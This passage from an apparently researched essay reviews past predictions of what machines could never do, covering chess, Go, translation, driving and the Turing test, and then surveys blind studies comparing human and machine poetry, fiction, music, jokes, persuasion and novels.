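Progress had started about ten years earlier. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a position partly by playing it out to the end many times with random moves. Programs using it reached the level of good amateurs. For AlphaGo, DeepMind combined the method with neural networks that estimated which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. The networks learned this from records of human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. This gave AlphaGo something like a player's eye for a position, which Dreyfus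 had thought impossible on a digital computer.

More computing power was also necessary. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, when chips were about 100 times better. Together these give about 7,500 times the computing power, a very rough figure because the processors were of different kinds. Hut's hundred years would have been a reasonable guess for the methods of 1997, which gained almost nothing from faster computers, but he didn't allow for somebody inventing a method that benefited from them.

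### Translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who had worked on machine translation, published his case against it in 1960. In his example, little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box won't fit in a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel thought that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. A program would need data on the sizes of toy boxes and of everything else that might appear in a sentence, and he considered giving a machine a universal encyclopedia too fanciful to discuss.

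Machine translation had disappointed Bar-Hillel. Early researchers solved many problems quickly and thought a working system was close, but these were "just the simplest ones", as he wrote in a passage Dreyfus quotes. By the mid-1960s, American government agencies had spent about $16 million on the field. In 1966 an official committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding stopped.

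Machines got past Bar-Hillel's limit because researchers stopped trying to give them the facts directly. In the late 1980s a group at IBM began training programs on pairs of texts that people had already translated, and in the 2010s researchers applied this approach to neural networks. Large language models then learned a good deal about boxes and pens just by being trained to predict text. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues published a test of similar puzzles, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019, nearly sixty years after Bar-Hillel described the limit, a language model was getting about 90% right.

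Translation as a whole is still contested. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then had professional translators compare the system's output with human translations for accuracy. The translators had no clear preference when they saw one sentence at a time, but they preferred the human version when they read whole articles. Systems have improved a great deal since, and informed people still disagree about whether they can match human translators on novels and poems.

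### Driving in traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a lorry driver turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers could not take over. The driver has to watch the road, listen, and guess what other drivers, pedestrians or a loose dog will do next. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine that anyone could discover a set of rules to reproduce this. A race for driverless vehicles that year supported their view. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held it in the Mojave Desert in March, and the best vehicle covered a little over seven miles of a course of about 142.

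Eighteen months later five vehicles completed a similar course. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. So this limit lasted about 16 years. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules for a left turn. Engineers instead combined detailed maps, laser sensors and neural networks trained on recordings of traffic.

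People inside the self-driving car industry made the opposite mistake and expected the technology too soon. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at sixteen. The boy would have turned sixteen around the end of 2019, when almost everyone still needed one.

By 2026 Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu does so in China. In a study of 56.7 million driverless miles published in 2025, Waymo's researchers reported far fewer injury crashes at junctions than they estimated for human drivers in the same places. Even though the company studied its own cars, this is strong evidence that they can handle left turns. But these services operate only in areas the companies have chosen and prepared, and remote staff can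 advise a car that gets stuck. No company yet sells a car that can drive with nobody at the wheel everywhere a licensed person could, including up an unmapped farm track in the snow.

### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University tried to identify the limits systematically in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, based on nine official ratings of what each job requires. The ratings served as measures of three "engineering bottlenecks": creative intelligence, such as originality; social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for someone; and perception and manipulation, such as working with the fingers in a cramped space. The paper became famous for putting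 47% of American jobs at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. It also implied that jobs involving a lot of creative or social work would be fairly safe for that long.

Within ten years, creative intelligence looked much less safe from automation. Since 2022 anyone has been able to get an illustration or a short story from a machine in under a minute, and experiments can now test whether the results match people's work. The record on social intelligence is mixed. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, finished in the top tenth of players in an online league of *Diplomacy*, a board game that people win largely by negotiating. Nobody has shown a comparable result for comforting a frightened patient. The prediction about physical manipulation has held up best, since robots still struggle with ordinary household objects.

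Specialists made this forecast carefully and knew the state of the art, but its results were mixed. Manipulation was a well-known problem that decades of work had not solved. They doubted that machines could be creative partly because creativity was hard to define clearly enough to program, the same kind of reasoning that misled Levy and Murnane about driving.

### Breakthroughs that came late or not at all

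Turing made an unusually specific forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought that by about 2000 an average interrogator in the imitation game would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from person after five minutes. In 2014 a program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. That met Turing's figure, although the pose excused a lot of bad answers. A more convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Turing's date was therefore 14 or 25 years too early, depending on which result we accept.

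In 1965 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. His forecast is close to the claim that no human activity will be clearly beyond machines in thirty years, but with a shorter deadline and a stricter standard. He was predicting what machines would be able to do, and he argued in the same book that people would still have jobs. By 1985 companies were selling programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders, but no machine could do most of what a secretary or a bricklayer did, and more than forty years later the forecast still hasn't come true.

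Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few areas of the intellect would remain outside the reach of machines. If a generation is thirty years, this was plainly false in 1997. It is debatable today, because Minsky wrote only of the intellect and allowed for a few exceptions. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Current systems can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but greasing an unfamiliar car is still much harder for machines.

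Smaller forecasts went wrong in the same way. Dreyfus records that Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1957, Edwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years. Bar-Hillel quoted this among the failed prophecies he collected, then passed on an estimate of five years for a reliable print reader. A machine that read ordinary books in most typefaces arrived only in 1976, so Bar-Hillel was too optimistic about reading print, though he was far too pessimistic in ruling out good translation.

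The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. That period ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but in the same essay he also wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees in a career. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women that reported in 2023, radiologists using an AI system found about 20% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without one, with 44% less reading to do. The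 radiologists still made the decisions, and their work also includes choosing the right scan, taking tissue samples and discussing results with surgeons. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been thinking only of reading images and had been wrong about the timing.

The table gives the error in years for each dated forecast. For each undated prediction of a limit, it gives the time until a machine passed that limit.

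| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Error or time the limit stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machines often pass as human in five minutes of typing | About 2000 | 2014 or 2025 | 14 or 25 years early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 30 years early |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program can interpret "pen" | None | Language models, about 2019 | Stood about 59 years |
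| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 1985 | Not by 2026 | At least 41 years early |
| Dreyfus, 1965: chess needs a new kind of computer | None | Deep Blue, 1997 | Stood 32 years |
| Minsky, 1967: few areas of intellect left | About 1997 | Disputed in 2026 | Decades early |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied it): average general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Not by 2026, if it includes greasing a car | At least 48 years early |
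| Hofstadter, 1979: unbeatable chess needs general intelligence | None | Deep Blue, 1997 | Stood 18 years |
| Vinge, 1993: means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Not by 2026 | At least 3 years early; wider range still open |
| Hut, 1997: a hundred years for Go | 2097 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 81 years too pessimistic |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: left turns in traffic | None | Public service, 2020 | Stood 16 years |
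| Frey and Osborne, 2013: three bottlenecks | 2023 to 2033 | Creative work contested, social work partly, manipulation still hard | No single figure |
| Urmson, 2015: no licence for his son | About 2020 | Most people still need one in 2026 | At least 6 years early |
| Hinton, 2016: networks better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Contested for some scans, not for the whole job | At least 5 years early on the shorter date |

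### How long a contest stays open

Chess is the clearest example of machines overtaking people, and Kasparov (2010) describes his own matches against them in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. He beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In 2003 he drew two matches against programs running on servers anyone could buy. He writes that these contests held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, because the computers "quickly went from too weak to too strong". In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, 5.5–0.5.

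The world chess champion's superiority over computers was in serious dispute for only about ten years, after roughly forty in which nobody doubted it. In Go, the shift took 19 months, from AlphaGo's defeat of the European champion in October 2015 to its defeat of the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. Computers also improved quickly at other games. Science News (1997) reported an event organiser's observation that no computer had been near championship level in any of the event's games ten years earlier, and that computers now had the edge in several.

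These figures measure machines against the best player. The contest can last much longer if it is counted from the point where machines match the average player, as it did in poker. The early records are also patchy. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites the Go programmer David Fotland's warning that the older data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

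Contests between people and machines can take longer to settle when there is no score. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether machines match professional translators, and better systems haven't ended the argument because critics can move from news to novels. But an activity stops being clearly beyond machines as soon as the contest begins. Chess reached that point some time in the mid-1990s, several years before people conceded that they had lost.

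A long period without progress is weaker evidence of a lasting limit than it seems. In 2005 a Go professional could have pointed to more than thirty years of weak programs, yet ten years later programs were about to challenge the top players. Still, someone who predicted in 1970 that Go would be far beyond machines for another thirty years would have been right.

### Whether the remaining limits will fall too

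Chess, Go, translation and driving are famous examples of supposed limits because machines succeeded at them. Limits that still hold get less attention. If an expert had said in 1970 that robots wouldn't be tidying children's bedrooms any time soon, the prediction would have been right, but people would have had little reason to repeat it. The famous cases are therefore weak evidence for the common argument that every supposed limit has fallen, so the rest will fall as well.

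Lists of failed breakthrough predictions have the opposite selection bias. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only forecasts that proved false or are still open, so it excludes successful ones such as those of David Levy, a Scottish chess champion. In 1968 he bet two AI researchers £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He recalls in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he later named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world champion. The archive also makes some forecasts look worse by shortening them, omitting that Vinge's range ran to 2030 and that Hinton allowed for ten years. It counts Hinton wrong because there are now more radiologists, but that is evidence about employment, not about whether people or machines read scans better.

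In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala couldn't score most of the predictions because their dates had not arrived, but they could show that the predictions differed so widely that most had to be wrong, and that the newer ones resembled those that had already failed. This is a reason to distrust a round number like thirty years, but it is not evidence that human-level AI is further away. Even if it were only a year away, every prediction whose date had passed would still have been wrong.

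Suppose we ignore the selection and take chess, Go, Bar-Hillel's sentence, city driving and short typed conversation as a fair sample of five predicted limits, all of which fell. If we began with no idea what share of limits fall, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next *k* will all fall after *n* have fallen without exception:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1)

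By this rule, the chance that the next limit falls is 6/7, or about 86%. The chance that the next 20 all fall is 6/26, or about 23%, and even 50 successes in a row would raise it to only about 72%. The claim requires all of them to fall, and the rule doesn't account for a deadline.

In 1965 Dreyfus drew up a table of activities that digital computers could not do, or could do only to a small extent. It included chess, Go, riddles, translating natural languages and recognising varied and distorted patterns. By 1995 computers could beat almost any ordinary chess player but not the champion, and the other four activities were still well beyond them. As of 2026, none of the five is clearly beyond machines. A prediction in 1965 that machines would overcome all of these limits would therefore have been correct only if it had allowed more than thirty years.

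What we can infer from a machine's success also depends on how it succeeded. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was poor evidence about translation or driving, because it could only play chess and those tasks needed different methods. If Hofstadter had been right, a machine that beat Kasparov could have moved on to poetry, and one success would have brought many others. Kasparov called Deep Blue intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is, and complained that chess programmers had given up trying to make a machine that thinks.

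AlphaGo's methods were soon extended to other games. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned Go without human games, could not have played chess unless a person reprogrammed it. DeepMind soon did roughly that. According to *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a single method, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It had to learn each game separately. All three have exact rules and a clear winner, so a machine can easily practise millions of games against itself. It can't get that much practice caring for patients or washing dishes in people's homes.

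Language models are the best reason to expect limits to fall together. The same kind of system translates Bar-Hillel's sentence, passes for human in Turing's game and answers Davis's question about the bishop, although nobody designed it specifically for any of these tasks. That makes it stronger evidence than chess for an argument from past successes. So far, most of these limits involve work with words, symbols and pictures, where there were already an enormous number of examples to learn from. Engineers have no comparable record of people greasing cars to train robots on, and they are still finding out how much of one they need.

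## Blind comparisons of human and machine creative work

Creative work can't be scored like a chess game, so researchers ask judges which of two works is better, or which one a machine made. In a blind comparison, the judges don't know who or what made each piece. The two questions can have different answers, since a machine's clumsy sonnet might pass as a schoolchild's, and readers might recognise a machine's story at once and still enjoy it more than a person's. The judges' preferences matter more than their guesses, because whether creative work is clearly beyond machines depends mostly on how good the machines' work is.

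### Sonnets, stories and dance music in 2016

In May 2016 Dartmouth College held contests for programs that wrote sonnets, wrote short stories or mixed dance music. Rockmore, one of the organisers, explained the rules in *Could artifical intelligence create culture?* Each writing program received a noun phrase such as "dog" or "cheese grater" and had to write a poem or story from it. The organisers planned to remove anything a machine had obviously made, mix the rest with human work and ask a panel which was which. The music programs started from a single track and built a 15-minute set out of a library of recordings. Students then danced to human and machine sets.

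The judges usually recognized the machine's work. No sonnet judge mistook a program's poem for a person's, and only one of the three story judges was wrong even once, according to Undark's *Can a Computer Be Creative?* The dance music was more convincing, and 39% of the audience attributed the winning set to a person. But only two programs entered for sonnets, three for stories and eight for music, and Rockmore knew of no companies among the entrants. The contests are therefore weak evidence of the best machines could do at the time. Still, nobody in 2016 had a much better storytelling program, and few informed people would have disputed that short stories were beyond machines.

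### Poetry

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, gave the opening lines of human poems to GPT-2, an early language model, and had it continue them. They ran two experiments with 830 participants in all. Participants could not reliably tell GPT-2's poems from human ones when people had picked out its best attempts, but they could when the researchers chose its poems at random. The random poems are the fairer test here because the claim is about machines working without human help.

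In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested machine-written poems without picking out the best ones. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and used the first five it produced for each. They then gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by one of the poets and five by the machine imitating that poet. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was by the poet or the machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated the poems, and on average they rated the machine's higher.

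Few of the participants read poetry often, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT-3.5 was a better poet than T. S. Eliot, who was also among the ten. Porter and Machery suggest that participants liked the machine's poems because they were easier to understand, and took the difficulty of the human poems as a sign that a machine had written them. The experiment shows that a machine could please ordinary readers with a single short poem. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a comparison of 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people, in which the models' range was much narrower. The models repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and the word "we", and their vocabulary was small.

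### Short fiction

In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University report a similar experiment with short stories. They took three stories from established literary journals and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, write three on similar themes. In the published version, according to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, 1,682 adults read one story each and rated the machine's stories higher for quality and for holding their interest. Another 905 people read a human story and a machine story on the same theme and guessed which was which. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. There were only three stories of each kind, so a different selection might have changed the result, especially since literary journals often publish demanding fiction.

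Readers who knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but those who knew a lot about fiction did not. Practice with chatbots can make a much bigger difference than this suggests. Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) quotes an account of an American experiment with nine people. The four who rarely or never used ChatGPT identified machine-written articles about as well as chance. The five who used chatbots almost every day were wrong, as a group, about only one text in 300. So when participants in an experiment can't tell the difference, the reason may be only that they haven't learned how.

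In the most informative test of literary prose, trained writers both wrote and judged the passages. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, from a set of 50 that included Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who wrote them.

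In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the trained readers at first preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time. General readers saw no clear difference in how well the passages matched the author's style, and thought the machines' writing was better.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. This reversed the verdict of the trained readers, who now had about a 58% chance of choosing the machine's passage for quality and 74% for style. For general readers the figures were 70% and 80%. The machine came out ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. Training it and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report a 62% preference for the fine-tuned machine among trained readers, but their paper seems to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count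 as a replication.

General readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the first set of passages. They scored 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained readers' change of mind is therefore the more striking result, and it seems to have happened because fine-tuning removed habits they disliked, such as piling up clichés. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, identified 97% of the original machine passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

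Even so, the task left out much of what writers do. The instructions specified the content in detail, so nobody had to invent a plot. The human writers were imitating someone else, which may not be what they do best. The pieces were also only 450 words, about a page and a half, and the researchers wrote that language models could not yet sustain quality and plot over thousands of words. But even with models from 2024, it is at least contested whether machines can write a page of literary prose as well as a trained writer.

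### Pictures, songs and jokes

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed about 11,000 readers 50 pictures, some by human artists and some by image generators, and asked which were which. The typical reader got 60% right, and the two pictures that readers liked most were both machine-made. But Alexander chose the pictures and left out machine images with obvious faults, so the test didn't measure whether image generators can discard their own bad work, as painters do.

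Tests of music have the same weakness. In 2025 the streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries, and only 3% correctly identified which were wholly machine-made. Random guessing would succeed about 12.5% of the time, so the tracks were probably untypical. In the same year, Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues asked listeners to tell human songs from songs that people had made with the music generator Suno. Listeners did little better than chance when the songs were paired at random, but they were right about two-thirds of the time when the two songs were similar. The oddities in a machine's country ballad are easier to hear beside another country ballad than beside a techno track.

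These tests measured whether listeners could identify the machine-made songs, not whether the songs were good. Some people do pay for machine-made music. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", a song credited to an apparently AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, reached the top of Billboard's chart of country downloads. It needed only about 3,000 sales, because few people still buy downloads.

In 2024, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz compared jokes by ChatGPT-3.5 with jokes by 105 ordinary adults given the same prompts, such as inventing a funny meaning for an acronym. About 70% of the 200 raters preferred the machine's jokes, which scored higher than those of 63% to 87% of the people, depending on the task. Because these people were novices and the fair comparison is with someone competent at writing comedy, Gorenz and Schwarz also compared ChatGPT's satirical headlines with real ones by the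 professional writers of *The Onion*. The 217 raters found the two sets about equally funny. That is good evidence about headlines, but there is no comparable result for an hour of stand-up.

A comparison of averages can also miss how well the best people do. In 2025, Zhikun Wu, Thomas Weber and Florian Müller compared memes captioned by people alone, by people with a language model's help, and by the model alone. On average the model's memes did best, but the funniest were by people working alone. The average matters most to someone who needs a hundred adequate jokes, and less to a comedian, who can keep the best one and throw away the rest.

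### Unusual ideas

Psychologists measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, with short tasks that a computer can score. One task is to name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the more creative half of the participants, as a group, scored above every model, and the top tenth were further ahead. The claim doesn't require machines to match the most inventive tenth of the population, so this result leaves the activity contested. The task is also very different from longer creative work, such as writing a play.

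Such scores don't measure how similar machines' ideas are to one another. If a thousand people ask a language model for a story, each may get a good one, but the stories may all be much the same. Other researchers had already shown that models' ideas are more alike than people's, but that could have been only because people have more bad ideas.

To find out, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, looked at the human ideas that models seldom produce. They compared college admissions essays, unusual uses for a brick or a knife, and advice to a student whose roommate is stealing food from the pizzeria where both of them work. For each task they gave the same prompts to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They measured how far each response departed from familiar ideas in three steps:

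1. They broke essays and advice into sentences, and lists of uses into single uses, and converted each into a set of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. They grouped similar meanings into clusters. With bricks, one cluster was about building things and another about weighing things down.
3. They gave a high score to a response that was far from every dense cluster, such as grinding up a brick to make dye, or that fell between clusters, such as playing "extreme Jenga" with bricks.

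On average, people scored about one standard deviation higher than the model on all three tasks. The human ideas that the model rarely came close to were no worse than other human ideas, and some were better. Essays with ideas further from the model's received higher creativity scores, by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of distance, and their writers had slightly higher test scores and college grades. On the practical advice task, answers further from the model's were more original and about as effective. People also scored well above a pool of 66 models on the brick task.

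Moon and colleagues also found that unusual human essays tended to get high creativity scores, while unusualness and score were almost unrelated among the model's essays. A machine's essay can score high for fresh wording while repeating a familiar idea, so judges who see one essay at a time will miss the repetition.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it shows only that the models rarely produce these ideas when prompted in the ordinary way, not that they can't. The main comparison also set 1,600 essays by different people against 1,000 essays by one model, which is closer to a single author than to a crowd. A single human novelist would be less varied than 1,600 applicants too. The 66 models are a fairer match for a crowd, but they learned from much the same text. The finding counts most against machines in work where success depends on doing something nobody else is doing.

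### Conversation and persuasion

GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's Turing test depended on instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. With them, participants took it for the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without them. The experiment involved 284 people, some of them students and the rest recruited online. Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same kind of persona. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, was taken for the human 23% of the time, which suggests that some of the judges weren't hard to fool. The conversations were also five-minute exchanges between strangers, so they are poor evidence of how a machine would do in the kind of conversation old friends have.

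Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or a language model without being told which, and rated the policy again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

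The human side was unusually strong, with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing on average, and earned more if they were more persuasive. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the machines moved them 4.6 points further. No individual among the 275 laypeople and debaters in the first two experiments matched the machines' average, which makes this stronger evidence than the results on memes or unrelated nouns.

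In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap, but the machines still led by 4.1 points. A machine normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The gap disappeared only when the researchers held the machines to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

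Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the number of factual claims the machines made, about 37 per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. People were about equally likely to be swayed by false claims and true ones. Typing faster is a fair advantage because speed is part of what a machine can do, as it is for a calculator. Even at human speed, the machines were level with some of the best debaters in the world.

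In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the effect on opinions had worn off. The machines' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. All the conversations were in text, between strangers, with people who had signed up for paid studies. An experienced negotiator meeting you in person, or a sister who has known you for forty years, may do much better. Persuading strangers by text is no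 longer clearly beyond machines, but these experiments don't show whether persuading people in person is.

### Telling people that a machine made it

Some experiments vary only who people think made a work. Sears and Weisberg told half their readers that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers gave higher ratings when they thought the author was human. The highest ratings went to machine-written stories that readers thought a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Haoran Chu of the University of Florida and a co-author had already found the same bias, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Porter and Machery found it for poems.

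These lower ratings are not evidence that machines write worse, because readers rate the same story lower when it is labelled as machine-written, even if a person wrote it. Readers who expect a machine's story to be shallow may read it less generously. Some might also notice real faults they would otherwise have forgiven, but this can't explain why they also mark down stories that people wrote.

Many readers want a novel to be well written, but they also want to know that somebody meant it, which is close to Jefferson's point about the sonnet. If people in 2056 can't tell machine novels from human ones and still prefer the human ones once they know, their preference will be about who wrote the novels. That preference could keep many novelists in work, but it would not mean that writing novels is beyond machines.

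The label doesn't seem to matter in every activity. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people that a machine had written a political message didn't make the message less persuasive. People reading an argument may care less about who wrote it than people reading a poem do.

### A novel of lasting merit

A long novel that people will want to read decades from now is the strongest candidate for writing that is still clearly beyond machines. A novelist has to keep characters consistent over hundreds of pages, let readers work some things out for themselves, and have something to say that justifies the length. Blind tests of a page or a short story can't measure these abilities, and testing whole books is difficult. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had language models write books averaging 49,000 words. People rated one book from each of ten models, but they read only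 five sampled passages per book to keep the work manageable. The paper notes that readers still found it hard to follow such long narratives consistently.

Machines can produce something in the form of a novel. The journalist David Corn gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude a plot, a few sentences long, about a failed writer who passes off an AI's book as his own. Claude produced a fifteen-chapter manuscript within minutes. In *I asked AI to write a novel. It’s not so bad*, Corn (2026) writes that he was worried by how readable it was, though he had supplied the plot himself and knew that Claude had written the manuscript.

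The faults critics find in machine fiction become more obvious in a longer book. *Fabula* (2026) lists repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind analysed more than 50,000 machine-written stories. These tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories left choices more morally ambiguous and moved around more in time. GPT models also relied too much on dream sequences, which a reader might forgive once in a short story but probably not repeatedly in a novel. According to the abstract quoted in beSpacific's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It’s Stupid and Bad*, the machines' stories were also more like one another than the human stories were.

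Some readers don't mind machine-written fiction. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon. Books with more than a quarter of their text apparently machine-written made up 20% of the sample and 12.1% of its sales in the period around publication. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the middle of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies. Other readers get fiction directly from chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found some kind of fiction-writing in more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined.

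These sales show that machine-written prose can satisfy people who read a lot of romance or crime. They don't show that a machine wrote the novels unaided. A book counted as substantially machine-written even if people wrote most of it, and a person may also have planned the plot, rewritten the weak chapters and thrown away earlier drafts. Among top-selling books with substantial machine text, those that earned more also tended to borrow more from other writers, a pattern Chakrabarty and colleagues did not find in the human-written ones. They measured borrowing by looking for phrases that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web.

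In 2026 critics alleged that machines had begun to win literary prizes. Readers and then a panel of five judges reduced the 7,806 entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize to five regional winners (The Free Press, 2026). An essay in New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) argued that one of the winners, "The Serpent in the Grove", had the rhythms and odd similes of GPT's prose, and the AI detector Pangram classified the story as wholly machine-written. The author, Jamir Nazir, insists the story is his own work, and the organisers have stood by him (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026).

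Pangram is better than most AI detectors. In a test by University of Chicago economists, it misclassified no more than five in a thousand human-written texts as machine-written, according to The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*. But it also classified the winning story of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing as machine-written. The organisers interviewed the author, Simbarashe Kundizeza, who had denied using AI, and had an independent investigator examine his drafts. They concluded that a person had written the story (Fleming, 2026, *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*).

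Nobody has established that a machine wrote either story. If one did, its work impressed expert judges who didn't know its origin, in competition with thousands of writers or with the best writers of a continent. That would be stronger evidence than any experiment on short fiction so far. Even a confession would leave open how many versions the author had generated and how much he had changed. A prize could settle this only by openly accepting machine entries, recording how each was produced and hiding that record from the judges.

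"Lasting merit" is also too high a standard, because few published novelists achieve it and nobody can recognise it for decades. A fairer test would be whether experienced editors who don't know the author would choose to publish a full-length literary novel that a machine wrote from a short request. No machine has openly passed this test, and most informed people would probably agree that none could in 2026. Literary novels therefore count against the claim for now.

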